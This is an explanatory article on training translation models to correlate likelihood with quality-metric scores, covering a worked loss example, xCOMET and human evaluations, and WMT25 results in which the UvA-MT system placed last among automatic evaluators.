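|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | −8 | −12 |
| B | 0.90 | −10 | −8 |
| C | 0.80 | −12 | −10 |

Before training, the model assigns the highest likelihood to the worst candidate. The standardised qualities are −1.22, 1.22 and 0, and the standardised log-likelihoods are 1.22, 0 and −1.22. Their products average −0.5, so the first part of the loss is 0.5. If the supervised term is the mean loss per token, it is 10/20 = 0.5 for candidate B, and the total loss is 1.0. After training, the correlation is 1, so the first part is −1. The supervised term is 0.4, and the total is −0.6.

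The supervised term is needed because correlation ignores the overall level of the values. Log-likelihoods of −112, −108 and −110 would also correlate perfectly with quality, even though the model would almost never produce any of the three translations. The supervised term would penalise this by rising to 5.4.

The loss also depends on how much the candidates differ in quality. If their scores were 0.90, 0.89 and 0.40, a perfect correlation would require nearly equal likelihoods for the first two. Two good wordings of the same sentence should therefore get similar likelihoods, which ordinary training on a single reference doesn't encourage. Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), the main rival method in the experiments, uses only the best and worst candidates and ignores how far apart their scores are. Its results levelled off at about eight samples per sentence, while those of the correlation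 method were still improving at 16.

The training is cheap. It changes only a small set of added weights, and a model with 7 billion parameters needs one GPU.

### Better translations

Wu and colleagues applied the method to two families of language models specialised for translation, Tower and ALMA. The table gives average xCOMET scores for Tower models translating from English into nine languages with a beam size of 5. TowerInstruct is the version that Tower's developers tuned on 637,000 examples.

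| Model | TowerInstruct | Trained on best samples only | CPO | Correlation method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower 7B | 85.5 | 85.4 | 87.2 | 88.0 |
| Tower 13B | 86.7 | 86.4 | 87.1 | 89.3 |
| Tower Mistral 7B | 86.7 | 86.5 | 88.6 | 89.4 |

GPT-4o scored 86.6 on the same texts. Imitating the best samples did not improve xCOMET scores, so the gains probably come from learning the differences between good and bad candidates. The method worked about as well when the Tower models sampled their own training translations.

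For ALMA, the correlation method gains about 1.0 xCOMET point over CPO in translation from English, not the 2.0 the paper reports. The paper miscalculates the average of the method's five scores as 94.43 instead of 93.43. The reported COMET gain of 0.5 is correct.

Human raters confirmed the improvement. Bilingual speakers scored 200 English-Chinese translations from Tower Mistral 7B before and after the training, on a scale from 0 to 6, without knowing which was which. The retrained model won 106 comparisons, lost 32 and tied 62, and its average score rose from 4.77 to 5.49. Perfect scores rose from 67 to 137, although 23 of the 67 translations that had been perfect became slightly worse. For English-Russian, the retrained model won 93 comparisons, lost 44 and tied 63.

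### Does likelihood rank rival translations better?

The training correlates likelihood with quality among translations of the same sentence. The most direct test would measure that correlation on new sentences, but Wu and colleagues don't report it. Their best evidence is a comparison between beam search and best-of-N sampling, which draws N translations and uses a quality model to choose one.

They used CometKiwi-XXL to choose translations and COMET to evaluate them, on four target languages. Before the training, beam search with a beam size of 5 did worse than choosing the best of 10 samples. Afterwards, it matched choosing the best of 100, which suggests that likelihood now ranks rival translations much better. Some of the gain must have another source, however, since the retrained model's random samples were also better.

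It is still unclear whether this training prevents the drop in quality previously seen with very wide beams. Wu and colleagues did not test exact search or beam sizes such as 200, so empty or truncated outputs may still have too much probability.

### Likelihood against expert ratings

A separate test measured how well likelihood ranks translations of different sentences by quality. It used about 1,000 translations per language pair (English-German and English-Russian) from a 2022 competition, with errors annotated by expert translators (MQM). Each translation's score was its mean log-likelihood per token.

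For English-German, training Tower 7B on more of the best samples raised the rank correlation with expert judgments from about 0.515 to 0.54, but not every language showed this gain. The correlation method improved the ranking much more. The retrained Tower 13B had a higher correlation than CometKiwi. The main findings also held for Russian.

This success is surprising because the loss doesn't directly reward ranking across sentences. A model could rank the candidates for every sentence perfectly and still score a poor translation of one sentence above a good translation of another, as in the earlier example of the greeting and the contract sentence.

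The training may help across sentences indirectly, by widening the gap in likelihood between good and bad translations of each sentence so that differences in difficulty between sentences matter less by comparison. If so, there is still room for improvement, because the differences in difficulty remain.

Wu and colleagues trained their model with the large XXL version of CometKiwi from 2023 but compared it with the smaller 2022 version, so they didn't show that it outperforms the version used to train it. They also stress that they used no human ratings, but their method depends on them indirectly because CometKiwi models learn from such ratings.

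More importantly for users, this test used translations from other systems. Wu and Monz (2025) later acknowledged in *UvA-MT at WMT25 Evaluation Task* that the test had not included the model's own output, where errors are probably harder to detect.

Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters generally improved the translations of both the TowerInstruct models and those trained on the best samples, but hardly changed how well likelihood followed expert ratings. Similarly, Cao and colleagues found that larger models were barely better calibrated on ordinary prose. The evidence is limited because only two sizes were compared, but it gives developers little reason to expect that a larger model alone will fix its confidence scores.

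Even a very high correlation with quality would not make the likelihood a rate of correctness, because correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the values. The training may also worsen calibration in the strict sense, because it moves probability away from what people write and towards what the metric scores highly. Wu and colleagues didn't measure this. To read the likelihood as a rate of correctness, a developer would still have to collect rated translations and check what share is acceptable at each likelihood.

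### What three metrics can't rule out

Training a model towards an automatic metric can raise its score without a matching rise in translation quality. To check for this, Wu and colleagues retrained Tower Mistral 7B separately towards each of three metrics and evaluated each version with all three. The table shows the average gain over TowerInstruct.

| Metric used to evaluate | Trained with CometKiwi-XXL | Trained with xCOMET | Trained with COMET |
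|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-XXL | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| xCOMET | 2.7 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| COMET | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Every version improved on all three metrics, so the model didn't just learn the quirks of one. But the metrics are closely related and could share the same errors. xCOMET was also not entirely independent, because Wu and colleagues used it to choose which saved version of each model to keep. The human ratings are better evidence that the translations improved. Neither the metric scores nor the human ratings show whether the likelihood itself now reflects the metrics' mistakes.

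At the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT25), automatic metrics and human raters disagreed widely about one system, Shy-hunyuan-MT. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that its developers had used two automatic evaluators as its training signal. The system came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human raters placed it considerably lower. In Egyptian Arabic, they gave it 3.2 points out of 100, compared with 77.0 for GPT-4.1.

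Wu and Monz entered their model, UvA-MT, in the same competition. They applied the correlation method to Gemma 3 12B, using CometKiwi-XXL as the teacher and GPT-4o-mini's translations of the competition's source texts as training data. Human raters scored UvA-MT and the original Gemma in five language pairs. UvA-MT was clearly better in three, including English-Italian, where it scored 71.8 points and Gemma scored 53.6. The two models were statistically indistinguishable in Serbian and Korean. Because UvA-MT was trained on the competition's source texts, its gains might be smaller on other texts.

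UvA-MT also had faults that metrics tend to miss. The automatic ranking put its Egyptian Arabic translations above GPT-4.1's, but human evaluators gave them only 29.0 points. Systems often wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, and Kocmi and colleagues note that quality-estimation metrics usually receive no information about the requested language.

The Serbian task called for Cyrillic, but 95.7% of the words in UvA-MT's translations were in Latin script, compared with 22.4% for the original Gemma. The training evidently made this worse, though the cause could be GPT-4o-mini's sample translations, the metric, or both. If the metric gives good scores to text in the wrong script, the training would not be expected to lower that text's likelihood.

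### Last of eleven as a judge

UvA-MT also entered the competition for automatic evaluators, using its mean log-likelihood as the quality score. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared the evaluators' scores with human ratings of about 20 translation systems per language pair. The texts were paragraphs chosen to be difficult to translate.

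They ran two tests. The first measures how often the evaluator agrees with people about which of two translations of the same paragraph is better, or that the two are equal. The second measures how well the evaluator ranks whole translation systems by their average quality. Neither test compares translations of different source texts. The table gives averages over the 14 language pairs that had human reference translations.

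| Evaluator | What it sees | Same paragraph | Whole systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF, character overlap | Translation and reference | 0.554 | 0.789 |
| MetricX-25, reference-free version | Source and translation | 0.524 | 0.681 |
| Sentinel, translation only | Translation | 0.494 | 0.572 |
| GPT-4.1, asked for a score | Source and translation | 0.489 | 0.849 |
| CometKiwi, 2022 version | Source and translation | 0.484 | 0.526 |
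| UvA-MT | Source and translation | 0.464 | 0.466 |
| Sentinel, source only | Source | 0.193 | 0.509 |

UvA-MT scored lowest overall among the eleven main entries. It did worse than an evaluator that was deliberately not shown the source text, and it ranked the better of two systems first only 46.8% of the time, slightly below chance.

UvA-MT did a little better than chance in the test on translations of the same paragraph. Its accuracy was 0.464, compared with 0.484 for CometKiwi and about 0.40 for guessing a winner each time. A guess would be right for about half of the 80.7% of pairs in which people rated the two translations differently. The source-only evaluator gives every translation of a paragraph the same score, so it is right only for the 19.3% of pairs that people rated equally.

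MetricX-25 is the most informative comparison because it also starts from Gemma 3 12B. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes it as a regression model trained on human ratings from earlier competitions to predict a quality score directly. Its lead over UvA-MT suggests that the same base model can judge translations much better when it learns a separate score than when its likelihood is used for both generating and judging them. The two also had different training data, so the design may not explain the whole difference.

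### Does it only favour its own translations?

Before the results came out, Wu and Monz warned that their model gives much higher scores to its own translations, so they expected the competition to be hard for it. This bias is a serious problem for anyone using likelihood to choose between systems. But it can't explain most of the poor result, because only 19 of the 190 pairs among the 20 systems include UvA-MT. Even if the model got all 19 wrong, it would need only 52% accuracy on the others to reach the reported total.

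Another analysis by Lavie and colleagues suggests a different cause. They repeated the system-level test using only translation systems unlikely to have been tuned towards metrics, mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services. This should have excluded UvA-MT's own output, yet UvA-MT's score fell from 0.466 to 0.374, while CometKiwi's rose from 0.526 to 0.551. This may be because the best language models translate more freely and a likelihood score penalises unexpected wording even when it is good, but nobody has tested this explanation.

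The poor result weakens the case that, after this training, likelihood can rank competing translations by quality in general. The training candidates all came from GPT-4o-mini, and a model may learn to rank one system's samples without learning to compare translations from 20 systems with different styles. The result doesn't refute the earlier success against CometKiwi, which came from a different test with different models and only two language pairs.

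UvA-MT was better at identifying very bad translations. In six language pairs, Lavie and colleagues tested how well each evaluator could identify translations that people had rated below 10 out of 100. They chose the best threshold for each evaluator afterwards. On average, UvA-MT came sixth of 45 automatic evaluators. For Serbian, its F1 score was 0.69, compared with 0.55 for CometKiwi. For Egyptian Arabic, it scored 0.76, no better than the source-only evaluator, while CometKiwi scored 0.84 and a second human rater scored 0.98.
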